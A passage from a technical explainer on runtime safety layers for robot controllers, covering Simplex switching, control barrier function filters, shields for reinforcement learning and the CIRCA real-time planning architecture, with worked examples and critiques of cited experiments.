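Handing control back as soon as the planner's command passes the test again can make the robot lurch between braking and accelerating. In the wall example, this happens after 0.6 seconds of braking, when the robot is 1.195 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s. Another period of acceleration would leave a gap of 1.00 m and a stopping distance of 1.00 m, so the command just passes. The next command fails, and the robot brakes again and comes to rest touching the wall. No rule has been broken, but the robot has needlessly used up the 0.29 m of clearance it would have kept by continuing to brake.

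The condition for returning control to the planner therefore has to be stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues propose two such conditions. In one, the decision module simulates the planner for several periods and returns control only if none of its commands would trigger another switch. In the other, it waits until the machine is far enough from the boundary. They used the distance rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the safety controller takes over when an obstacle would come within 0.41 m, and the planner regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five periods at full speed.

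The choice of return condition does not affect safety as long as every state that meets it also passes the ordinary test. Phan and colleagues found that their results depended little on the exact thresholds.

### Why spend effort on a simple core?

Sha's 2001 paper gives a more general reason for the design, based on how engineers should divide a limited budget. It starts from three postulates. The first is that more complex software is harder to make reliable. The second is that extra effort brings diminishing returns, because the first bugs are quick to find and the last ones very hard. The third is that every budget is finite, so a team that writes three versions of a program has a third of the effort for each.

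Foo's slides give a formula that fits the first two postulates:

$$R = e^{-kCt/E},$$

where $R$ is the probability that the software runs for a time $t$ without failing, $C$ is its complexity, $E$ is the development effort and $k$ is a constant. Complexity here means the work of verifying the program, roughly the number of cases that testers have to consider, and has nothing to do with how long the program takes to run.

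Suppose three teams write independent versions and the system uses the majority's output. Each version gets a third of the effort, so its reliability is $r = e^{-3kCt/E}$. The system works if at least two versions work, which has probability $3r^2 - 2r^3$. A recovery block instead runs one version, tests its result, and tries the next version if the test fails. With a perfect test, the recovery block fails only if all three versions fail. The table compares these designs in units where $kCt = 1$, for a small total effort and for one a hundred times larger.

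| Design | Chance of failure, $E = 10$ | Chance of failure, $E = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| One version, whole budget | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Three versions, majority vote | 16.7% | 0.0027% |
| Three versions, perfect test | 1.7% | 0.0000027% |
| Simple core: a tenth of the complexity, half the budget | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The last row shows the Simplex option, whose core consists of the safety controller and the decision module. The figure assumes the worst case, in which the complex controller fails on every mission. The core's failure rate is a fifth of the single version's because the core has a tenth of the complexity and receives half the effort. In this model, a core has a lower failure rate than a single large program whenever its share of the complexity is smaller than its share of the effort.

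Voting does badly on the small budget. In the right-hand column, however, it overtakes a single version once the single version would succeed on more than about 96% of missions, and with the large budget it also beats the simple core. This does not support the claim in Foo's slides that a single version is better "nearly all the time". Safety-critical systems belong in this high-reliability range, so the formula alone does not justify preferring a simple core to diverse versions.

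The case against voting rests on doubt that versions fail independently. Sha assumes independence to keep the comparison fair, but Foo notes that no method can ensure it and that the aviation software guideline DO-178B discourages voting. If only 6% of each version's failures affect all three versions at once, the ranking reverses, and the simple core beats voting even with the large budget.

The assumption of a perfect test is just as doubtful. If the test misses one failure in a hundred, the 0.0000027% in the table rises about a thousandfold. Simplex also needs a test, but an easier one, because its decision module only has to judge whether the machine would still be recoverable after a command, not whether the command is correct.

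The formula also treats complexity as a single number. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of the problem from that of the program and of the computation. A program that brakes is short, but deciding when braking will work on a wet floor is still a hard problem. Sha chose the exponential because it fits his postulates, so the percentages illustrate the argument and do not predict the failure rate of any real system.

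A sorting exercise in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, course slides based on Sha's own, shows how the split between complex and simple parts works. A student must write a sorting program and gets an A if it is correct and fast, a B if it is correct but slow, and an F if it is wrong. He can write bubble sort, which is slow, but has only a 50% chance of writing the faster quicksort correctly. The solution is to run quicksort and then pass its output to bubble sort. If the list is already in order, bubble sort finishes after one pass. If not, bubble sort sorts it, but slowly. This fails if the faulty quicksort loses an item or never finishes, which is why the complex controller needs a separate memory space and a limit on its processor time.

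Physical machines are well suited to this kind of repair because a wrong command moves them only gradually away from where they should be, and a controller that takes over in time can bring them back. Foo calls this forward recovery and cites as an example the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

### Retraining the controller that lost control

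Switching back to the complex controller is of little use if it then makes the same mistake. In Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, the complex controller is a neural network that learns from its rejected commands. While the safety controller drives, the network keeps computing commands, but the machine does not execute them. Software simulates the next period under each command and gives a large penalty if the command would have taken the machine out of the safe set, or a score for performance otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network to earn higher scores. The decision module checks the updated network's commands as before.

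They chose penalties after comparing two ways of training a network to balance a simulated pendulum. In one, the safety controller's command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own command and the run ended safely. After a million training steps, they tested the networks from 1,000 starting states without replacing any commands. Networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. The result was the same for two learning algorithms. A network trained only on corrected commands probably never learns what its own bad commands lead to, so a safety layer that corrects mistakes during training without penalizing them can leave the planner dependent on it.

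The main test used the simulated rover, which had to reach a target through 12 round obstacles. It ran from 10,000 random starting points, and the safety controller took over in 456 of these runs. The safety controller drove for about 71,000 steps in total, an average of 16 seconds per takeover run, and the network received one update at each step. The researchers then compared the original and retrained networks, running both without a safety layer from the same 1,000 starting points.

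| | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from situations the rover met. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that layout. Eight unrecoverable runs in 1,000 is also far too high a rate for a rover without a safety layer.

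The researchers also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed from the body, so the safety controller can only switch the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the network, and the safety controller had to step in during 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. They report only 61 updates to the network although 250 runs triggered retraining, which is not quite consistent. The stated safe range is 4 to 11 mmol of glucose per litre, but the guarantee covers only the lower limit, because the test for a recoverable state ignores the upper one and switching off the pump does not prevent high blood sugar.

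### A pendulum and a rover in 2025

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* puts the two controllers in separate virtual machines on one chip. A hypervisor, a small program beneath them, isolates them and lets them exchange data through shared memory. On the pendulum, one virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network, while the other runs a real-time operating system with the safety controller and the decision module. Only the second virtual machine can access the sensors and the motor.

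The network has only 769 parameters, and the researchers trained it in simulation. The decision module runs every 2 milliseconds and computes an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. When the index reaches 1, the safety controller takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Because the pendulum's state has four dimensions, the region where the network may resume control has only 1% of the volume of the region where it may keep control. The module also switches to the safety controller if the network's output arrives late. In one trial, the researchers pushed the pendulum hard and the network drove it towards instability. The safety controller took over, restored balance and returned control to the network.

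The switching decision takes little time. Computing the index took at most 0.4 microseconds and the switching logic at most 3.1 microseconds. A full round through the network took up to 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control period, and the 10,000 measurements cover only 40 seconds of balancing. A longer test might find late outputs. These would trigger the safety controller, so they would reduce performance more than safety.

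The decision module checks the current state but skips the one-step prediction, the mistake that sends the robot into the wall in the example above. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because timing was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region is much smaller than the real one, and they saw no failure in extensive experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable state on the boundary of the estimate. These results make the shortcut plausible for this pendulum, but they don't prove it safe.

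Their second machine, a Scout Mini rover, drove along a laboratory corridor of about 20 metres with a left and a right turn. A laser scanner measures distances ten times a second. The safety layer defines three zones around the rover and limits its speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is in the outermost zone and 1 m/s when one is in the next. If an obstacle is in the innermost zone, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

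The team set the zone sizes by trial because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. They drove the rover straight at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the layer commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, which normally stay below 1 m/s. The rover weaved more and the zones slowed it several times, but it finished the course.

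That last run is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had made the side zones small to avoid constant false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. They justified this by the network's low speed, but that justification does not hold under the simulated attack. The rover reached the end without touching the walls in the run they report, but they did not test the side zones at top speed as they did the front one.

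The paper also reports that the team had to divide the Ethernet and USB ports between the two virtual machines. The rover's safety software needed two processor cores instead of the pendulum's one, and it ran on a stripped-down Linux, which is harder to verify than the pendulum's real-time system. Crenshaw had found that the requirements of a Simplex design are hard to predict without building one, and the differences between these two prototypes support that finding.

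### What the switch costs

Every Simplex design needs a safety controller that works from everywhere in the safe set. Braking is often enough for a rover. An inverted pendulum falls when its motor stops, so it needs a second controller that can balance it. Crenshaw adds that the layer can protect only properties the system can observe, and only against faults the developers anticipated. A faulty sensor would have toppled the early pendulum despite the switch. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds a monitor for physical failures as a second trigger for switching.

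Another drawback is conservatism. Underestimating the safe set causes needless interventions, and strict return conditions keep the slower controller in charge for longer. Foo's slides treat this as a minor problem, because a high-performance controller usually has a smaller stable region than the safety controller and so rarely reaches the boundary. That is reasonable for a controller that holds a machine at a fixed point, but a robot in a narrow corridor spends much of its time near the boundary, as the Pisa team's side zones show. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by generating switching logic that keeps the complex controller active for as long as possible while remaining provably correct.

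The switch is also abrupt. In the second cycle of the wall example, the planner commanded an acceleration of 1 m/s², but the robot braked at its full 2 m/s². Braking at about 0.11 m/s² for that one period would have been enough to keep the robot in the safe set.

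## Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter corrects the planner's command by sending the motors the closest command that keeps the machine in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call the standard design an active set invariance filter. Many papers name it after the control barrier function at its centre.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It shows which commands are acceptable, whatever controller they come from, whereas the barrier certificates described earlier prove that one fixed controller is safe.

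Nagumo's theorem requires only that $h$ does not decrease on the boundary. A filter cannot use that rule directly, because the boundary is infinitely thin and a machine that checks its state ten times a second would jump across it. The filter therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere in the set:

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The constant $\alpha$, in units of one per second, limits how fast $h$ may fall relative to its current value. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule reduces to Nagumo's condition. If a machine always uses up its margin as fast as the rule permits, $h$ shrinks exponentially without reaching zero.

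The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands that the motors can deliver. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as a force or torque usually does, this is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly.

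The robot is 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s². Its barrier function is $h = d - v^2/2a = 3 - 2.25 = 0.75$. With acceleration $u$, $h$ changes at a rate of $-v - vu/a$, or $-3 - 1.5u$. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition becomes $-3 - 1.5u \ge -0.75$, so $u$ can be at most −1.5 m/s². The planner requests +1 m/s², and the filter changes this to −1.5 m/s². In the same state, the Simplex decision module let the planner accelerate for one more period.

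With only one motor, the filter sends the smaller of the planner's command and the limit $a(\alpha h/v - 1)$, so it doesn't need a solver.

Finding $h$ is most of the difficulty. The obvious choice for the wall, $h = d$, fails because the distance changes at the rate $-v$, which does not depend on the acceleration the filter adjusts. Including the stopping distance in $h$ solves this. The function must also leave at least one permitted command in every safe state. In the wall example, full braking is always permitted. Hobbs and colleagues give another example, a spacecraft with a limit on its rotational energy. That energy stays constant when the thrusters are off, so zero torque is always permitted. The filter does not need a separate safety controller in either case.

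### Choosing the rate

The rate determines whether the robot brakes early and gently or late and hard. The table shows the robot over three 0.1-second control periods from the same starting point, with a planner that keeps requesting +1 m/s². The last column gives the highest steady speed that each design allows 3 m from the wall.

| Design | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Steady speed allowed at 3 m |
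|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | −1.50 m/s² | −1.53 m/s² | −1.55 m/s² | 2.0 m/s |
| Filter, $\alpha = 4$ | 0 | −0.80 m/s² | −1.25 m/s² | 3.0 m/s |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | +1.00 m/s² | −0.11 m/s² | −2.00 m/s² | 3.3 m/s |
| Simplex switch | +1.00 m/s² | −2.00 m/s² | −2.00 m/s² | 3.3 m/s |

A rate of 10 lets the robot use its whole margin within one control period. The filter then behaves almost like the switch, except that it brakes at 0.11 m/s² in the second cycle and doesn't brake fully until the third. With a rate of 1, the filter never needs to brake harder than about 1.6 m/s², but it slows the robot at speeds from which it could easily stop.

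Rates above 10 are dangerous here because the filter enforces the condition only when it computes a command, and the motors then hold that command for 0.1 seconds. At a rate of 20, the filter would also allow the second acceleration, after which the robot could no longer stop before the wall.

A low rate also gives some protection against modelling errors. Suppose again that the designer assumes the brakes can deliver 4 m/s² when they can deliver only 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter never commands more than 1.9 m/s² from this starting point, so the error does no harm. With $\alpha = 2$, after about 0.55 seconds the filter commands more than the brakes can deliver, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

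### How filters fail

Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chatter, the rapid alternation of commands that switching can cause. Jäger and colleagues list chatter among their reasons for choosing a switch over a filter. The wall formula partly explains the disagreement, because it shows that a filter's output can change very steeply with the state, even though it changes smoothly. An error of 1 cm in the measured distance moves the limit by $0.01\,a\alpha/v$. At 0.2 m/s with a rate of 10, this is 1 m/s², half the robot's braking power, so ordinary sensor noise makes the command jump from one cycle to the next. With a rate of 1, it is 0.1 m/s². Chatter is visible in a recording of the commands and eventually wears the motors.

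In a deadlock, the robot stands still while the planner keeps commanding it to move. For example, a robot may steer straight for a goal on the other side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall, and the rest carries the robot sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. The robot has broken no rule, so a safety log shows nothing wrong. Control theorists have known since at least 2020 that barrier-function filters can create stable resting points of this kind, a result that *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites. Later work, cited in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), also covers filtered machines that circle forever or drift away without limit.

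The optimisation can also have no solution. If avoiding the wall requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, but a vehicle close behind limits braking to 1 m/s², no command satisfies both constraints and the solver returns an error. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for this case, which means the filter again includes a Simplex switch.

A safety filter must compute its correction within the control cycle, because a late correction is as bad as none. Quadratic programmes are quick to solve, but Jäger and colleagues point out that some machines need harder, non-convex optimisation, whose worst-case run time is difficult to bound. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proposes replacing the solver with a closed-form solution for one family of filters.

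### Filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre

For many machines nobody can write down a good $h$. A backup filter builds one at run time. It simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state and uses the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as $h$. It also computes how a small change in the current state would shift each later point on the path, so it can impose the barrier condition at every sampled point and at the end. It then chooses the command closest to the requested one that meets all these conditions. The filter keeps the manoeuvre possible but does not make the machine carry it out.

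In each cycle, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts close to the planner's command and brings the robot into a known safe set, rather than relying on a fixed manoeuvre. It applies only the first command in the sequence. It needs less preparation than other filters but more computation while the robot runs.

### Filters and switches compared

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares a backup filter with two switching designs that use the same backup manoeuvre. Model predictive shielding, the simpler switch, lets the planner act for one period if the backup would still work afterwards. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the planner could continue before the backup has to take over, and leaves the planner in control if it finds any such time. Since one period is among the times it tries, gatekeeper accepts every state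 that model predictive shielding accepts.

In one simulation, a robot has to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. Its backup manoeuvre is to shelter in a side pocket. In another, a car drives along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the adjacent lane, and its backup manoeuvre is to change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

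| | Planner's command unchanged, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Planner's command unchanged, motorway | Average computing time, hallway / motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup filter | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

The filter and the simpler switch kept sending the robot back to the pocket and never let it reach the goal. On the motorway, both made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear. According to Kim and colleagues, both results occurred because the two designs test whether the backup would work now or a moment from now, but not whether the planner's own course is safe. Gatekeeper let the robot leave the pocket after the obstacle had passed, because the simulation showed that the backup would become possible again further along.

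These results contradict the usual claim that filters are less intrusive, although the measure puts filters at a disadvantage by counting a 1% correction the same as a full override. The sample is also small, with five simulated trials per scenario, and Dimitra Panagou, one of the researchers, helped to develop gatekeeper. But a robot that never arrives has failed, however interventions are counted. The filter was also slow on the motorway, where it used more than half of the 50-millisecond control period on average.

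Gatekeeper has to simulate the planner for up to ten seconds ahead, a requirement the table does not show. That was possible here because both planners were control programs that the layer could run in simulation. A layer beneath a language model or a human driver has no such simulation, but it can still use the one-period switch or the filter, which need only the current command.

Engineers can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safety controller more weight as the machine approaches the boundary. This avoids the jolt of switching controllers, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel out. If the planner steers left around a pillar and the safety controller steers right, the averaged command drives the machine straight into it.

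### Shields for discrete decisions

Many planners choose from a short list of actions, such as "go to the next room" or "wait". Small numerical corrections don't apply to these actions, so the layer removes dangerous ones from the list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate such a layer, called a shield, automatically from rules in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the battery is never empty away from the charger".

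For example, a delivery robot might use one unit of charge per step, whether it moves one cell or waits. A program first marks the states that break the rule, where the robot has no charge left and is at least one cell from the charger. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, such as having one unit left when the charger is two cells away. It repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states, where the charge is at least equal to the distance to the charger, serve as the safe set.

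If the robot has six units of charge and is five cells from the charger, the shield permits a step toward the charger, which leaves five units for four cells, or a wait, which leaves five units for five cells. It blocks a step away, which would leave five units for six cells. If people or other machines also act, a state counts as safe only if the robot has an action that keeps it safe whatever they do.

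Like a filter, a shield needs a model, in this case an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The 2017 paper names this requirement as the method's main drawback. A shield also has no natural "closest" action to substitute when it blocks the planner's choice. Several safe actions may remain, and *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) treats choosing among them as a separate optimisation.

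### What a safety layer does to a policy in training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A shield or filter can run only after this training or also during it, when it prevents accidents and often speeds up learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielding during training in two grid worlds. In one, an unshielded policy learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training, while shielded policies earned high rewards early with only a few violations. In the other, the unshielded policy never learned to avoid a pursuer, and its reward stayed low.

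A safety layer added only after training often works against the policy. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps pushing against the limit while the filter pushes back. This produces chatter, which they measure by how much the command changes from one cycle to the next. In their experiment, a small drone tracked its path poorly when they added a filter to a policy trained without one. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and tracked the path better. They also subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of each correction's size. A correction is a sign of danger before any rule is broken, and a larger correction means a more dangerous command.

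As the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues suggested, a policy trained behind a layer may come to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies on a pendulum and two simulated spacecraft docking tasks. In the two-dimensional docking task, policies trained behind a switching layer succeeded in 92% of tests with the layer on and 34% with it off. When training penalized each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%, so the policies depended on the layer less but also did worse with it. In the three-dimensional task, the penalty raised success from 50% to 89% with the layer on and from 44% to 92% with it off. The results also varied with the random seed used in training.

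In these experiments, policies trained with switching did better than those trained with filtering when both were tested with the safety layer off. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switch intervenes only at the last moment, so the policy explores more, while a filter steers it away earlier and gives it more repetitive experience. The ranking may not hold for a robot whose layer always stays on, since performance with the layer on matters more there.

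*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that filtering need not limit how good the policy can become. But if a filter blocks a safe manoeuvre that the task requires, as the backup filter did in the hallway, training with that filter in place will not produce the manoeuvre. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a practical benefit from filtering for policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Training without the safety layer and its penalty shortened the average time between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, so the controller had to communicate more often. The experiment removed the layer and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects.

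Recent work also trains the filter itself for machines too complicated for a hand-made $h$. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for the action closest to the policy's that a learned safety estimate accepts, and falls back on a learned backup policy if it finds none. Policies trained and deployed with the same filter learned strategies that avoid needless interventions. However, learning the filter gives up the safety guarantee. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its safety proof does not cover the controller that runs on the robot.

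## Meeting deadlines while the planner is still computing: CIRCA

A switch or a filter judges one command at a time, using a calculation short enough to run in every control cycle. Many robots must also respond to outside events, such as an alarm or a part arriving on a conveyor belt, each with its own hard deadline. The robot has one arm, a few sensors and a limited processor for all of these responses, and the responses it needs depend on what it is doing at the time. In the early 1990s, David Musliner, Edmund Durfee and Kang Shin at the University of Michigan designed the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA), in which the planner works out the responses in advance.

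The planner cannot compute these answers on demand because its run time varies too much. In his doctoral thesis, *CIRCA*, Musliner (1993) explains that reserving processor time for the worst case leaves the processor idle almost all the time, and that a planner that learns may have no worst case to reserve for. Engineers can instead stop the search at the deadline and use the best answer so far, but then they cannot promise that it is good enough.

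Other researchers had dropped the search and built robots from simple rules that connect sensor readings directly to actions. These robots reacted quickly, but their designers had no proof that they reacted quickly enough. Musliner defines a system as real-time if its designer can show beforehand that it will be fast enough for its surroundings. He gives the example of a database that answers within a few seconds, which people call real-time until someone uses it for a task that needs answers in milliseconds.

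CIRCA keeps the slow planner but doesn't require it to meet deadlines. The planner designs the quick reactions that do have to meet them, and a separate program carries those reactions out. Musliner describes the aim as being "intelligent about real-time" instead of intelligent in real time.

### Keeping the old plan running

CIRCA has three parts. The AI subsystem contains the planner. The scheduler puts the planner's reactions in an order that meets their deadlines. The real-time subsystem runs on its own processor and executes the result, called a control plan.

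A control plan consists of test-action pairs. One pair for a packing robot tests whether the gripper is holding a rectangular part and, if so, places the part in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5, and the pair must run at least once every 11.2 seconds. The real-time subsystem loops through the pairs in a fixed order, running each test and carrying out the action if the test succeeds. It has no other duties, and it accepts no interrupts because they could delay a reaction by an unpredictable amount.

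The real-time subsystem even communicates with the planner through test-action pairs. When a new plan is ready, one pair reads a limited piece of it on each pass, so a long message cannot hold up the other reactions. In most of Musliner's experiments, the limit was 500 characters, which took about 15 milliseconds to read. Once the whole plan has arrived, another pair tests whether the robot is in a state that both the old and the new plan can handle. If it is, the real-time subsystem switches plans by changing a few pointers.

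Until then, the old plan keeps the robot safe, however long the planner takes. This works only if the old plan can run indefinitely, so each plan has to cover every state that might arise while it runs, including after it has reached its goal. For example, one plan might take a mobile robot along a hallway to a door, and the next might take it through the door. The robot can stop at the door and wait until the second plan is ready.

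### The packing robot

Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, explain the method with a simulated Puma industrial robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. A part that reaches the end of the belt stays there until the next part arrives and pushes it off. The parts may be fragile or explosive, so letting one fall counts as a catastrophic failure. An alarm light can also come on at any time, and the arm then has 30 seconds to push a button.

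The parts come in several shapes, and the planner needs an unpredictable amount of time to work out how to pack a new shape. While it searches, the arm stacks parts of that shape on a table, and if the table fills up, the plan stops the belt. A slow planner therefore delays the packing but does not make parts fall.

CIRCA separates control-level goals, which have hard deadlines, from task-level goals, which the robot may miss without disaster. Catching every part and answering every alarm are control-level goals. Filling the box is a task-level goal, so the arm may put a part on the table instead if the alarm goes off on the way.

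### How the planner rules out a failure

The planner's model consists of states and the changes between them. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, for instance that the arm is moving towards the box with a part in its gripper and the alarm is off. A single failure state represents every outcome that breaks a control-level goal. The three kinds of change differ in when they can happen.

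| Change | Example | Earliest moment | Latest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The alarm light comes on | At once | May never happen |
| Timed transition | An unanswered alarm becomes a failure | After a minimum delay, here 30 seconds | May never happen |
| Action | The arm pushes the button | After the reaction's shortest run time | After one full interval plus the reaction's longest run time |

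The planner uses these times to rule out failures. If the latest time an action can finish is before the earliest time a timed transition can happen, the action pre-empts the transition, and the planner can delete that transition from the model. An event may happen immediately, so no action can pre-empt it. If an event leads straight to failure, no control system can guarantee safety.

To build a plan, the planner starts with the states the robot might be in now. It takes one of them and adds every state that an event or the passage of time could lead to. If a timed transition leads to failure, the planner considers only the actions fast enough to pre-empt it and picks the one with the best score, looking a few steps ahead. If no action is fast enough, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Otherwise, it moves on to the next state. Once the planner has examined every state in the set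 and none leads to failure, the robot can stay within the set for as long as the plan runs. The set plays the same role as the safe set of a Simplex design, but its boundary depends on time instead of distance.

Suppose the alarm goes off while the arm is carrying a part. The arm has to halt, put the part on the table and push the button. The planner cannot count on the movement towards the box ending by itself, because a timed transition may never happen. It therefore treats pushing the button as a single action that takes at most 3.5 seconds and always succeeds.

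In one version of the packing task, the model had more than 5,100 states. The planner examined only 330 of them, because each action it chose made other states impossible. Under the finished plan, the robot could reach only 158.

The planner also shortens the tests. It had chosen to push the button in four states, each described by 11 facts, but the final test checks only whether the alarm is on and the gripper is empty. Many other states would pass this test, but the planner has worked out that none of them can occur. If the model is wrong about which states can occur, the arm may push the button in a state for which the planner never chose that action, a risk that Musliner and colleagues do not discuss.

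### From a deadline to a maximum interval

A reaction may need to run often even if the event it answers is rare. In the worst case, the event happens just after the test has read the sensors. The reaction misses it, starts again after one full interval $P$, and needs its longest run time $C$ to finish. If failure can occur after a delay $D$, the plan is safe when

$$P + C < D.$$

The maximum interval is therefore just under $D - C$. A fast reaction that runs too rarely can miss a deadline that a slower one would meet by running more often.

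Answering the packing robot's alarm takes up to three actions in a row. The 30 seconds begin when the light comes on and do not start afresh after each action, so the intervals and run times of the whole chain have to fit:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (P_i + C_i) < D.$$

This leaves the planner free to choose how to divide the spare time among the reactions. The planner's first rule gave longer reactions longer intervals, in proportion to their run times. Musliner and colleagues show that this fails for two reactions that take 10 and 100 milliseconds and share a deadline of 500 milliseconds. The spare time is 390 milliseconds, and the rule gives the short reaction an interval of 35. But the long reaction occupies the processor for 100 milliseconds without a break, so no schedule can run the short one every 35. The improved rule first gives each reaction at least as much time as the longest one needs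 and then divides the rest. The intervals become 117 and 272 milliseconds, and the two reactions can take turns.

### Fitting the reactions into a cycle

In an invented example, a robot must answer an alarm within 120 milliseconds. The reaction takes 20 milliseconds, so it must start at least every 100. A second reaction takes 40 milliseconds and a third takes 50, and each must start at least every 120 milliseconds.

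| Repeating schedule | Cycle length | Longest wait between alarm checks | Slowest answer to the alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 40 | 60 ms | 60 ms | 80 ms | Works, without the third reaction |
| Alarm, 40, 50 | 110 ms | 110 ms | 130 ms | Alarm answered 10 ms late |
| Alarm, 40, alarm, 50 | 130 ms | 70 ms | 90 ms | The other two start 10 ms late |

No other order works. The second and third reactions cannot both fit between two alarm checks, and if an alarm check separates them, each has to wait 130 milliseconds for its next turn. The three reactions together need only 95% of the processor's time (20/100 + 40/120 + 50/120), but the real-time subsystem cannot use the remaining 5% because it cannot interrupt one reaction to run another.

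CIRCA's scheduler looks for such a cycle by simulating the reactions running in sequence. At each step it picks the reaction with the nearest deadline, but if there is time to spare before that reaction has to start, it first runs the suitable reaction that has waited longest. It then searches the resulting sequence for a stretch that can repeat forever without missing a deadline. If it finds none, the planner has to change the plan.

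Choosing the nearest deadline does not always find a schedule here when one exists, although Musliner writes that it does. It would if the processor could interrupt its tasks. Suppose the second and third reactions may each wait 130 milliseconds, so that the last schedule in the table works. A scheduler that always picks the nearest deadline would run the alarm reaction three times in a row, then the other two. The next alarm check would come 110 milliseconds after the previous one, which is too late. Running other reactions early often avoids this problem, but not always. Safety is not affected, because the scheduler checks every cycle it accepts, but it may reject a plan that would have worked. Musliner and colleagues call the scheduler the system's "weak link" because its failures leave capacity unused.

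### What the planner may give up

If the third reaction in the invented example serves only a task-level goal, the planner may move it from the cycle to a list of best-effort reactions. The real-time subsystem runs these in the time left over when a guaranteed reaction finishes early, usually because its test fails. Here the third reaction would never run, because it needs 50 milliseconds and even the longest guaranteed reaction leaves at most 40.

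A better choice is a rougher version of the third reaction that takes 35 milliseconds. The cycle is then 95 milliseconds long, and the robot responds to the alarm within 115 milliseconds. The planner can also change the surroundings. If the second and third reactions both deal with parts on a conveyor belt, slowing the belt by about 6% gives each reaction 130 milliseconds, and the planner can use the alternating schedule.

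The planner must not call the plan guaranteed if the alarm reaction runs every 110 milliseconds, and it must not make the cycle fit by assuming a run time shorter than the true worst case. When nothing else works, CIRCA can leave a control-level goal unguaranteed and treat the reaction as best effort. The planner's model still shows which failure has become possible, so the robot's operator can decide whether to accept the risk.

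Musliner tested these compromises on the simulated packing robot. A careful way of placing parts took 4 seconds, and a rough one took 2.5 seconds but needed an inch of clearance around each part. In 100 trials, the careful method packed an average of 45 parts into a box, and the rough one packed 26. But the rough method let the scheduler guarantee plans for faster belts and more frequent alarms.

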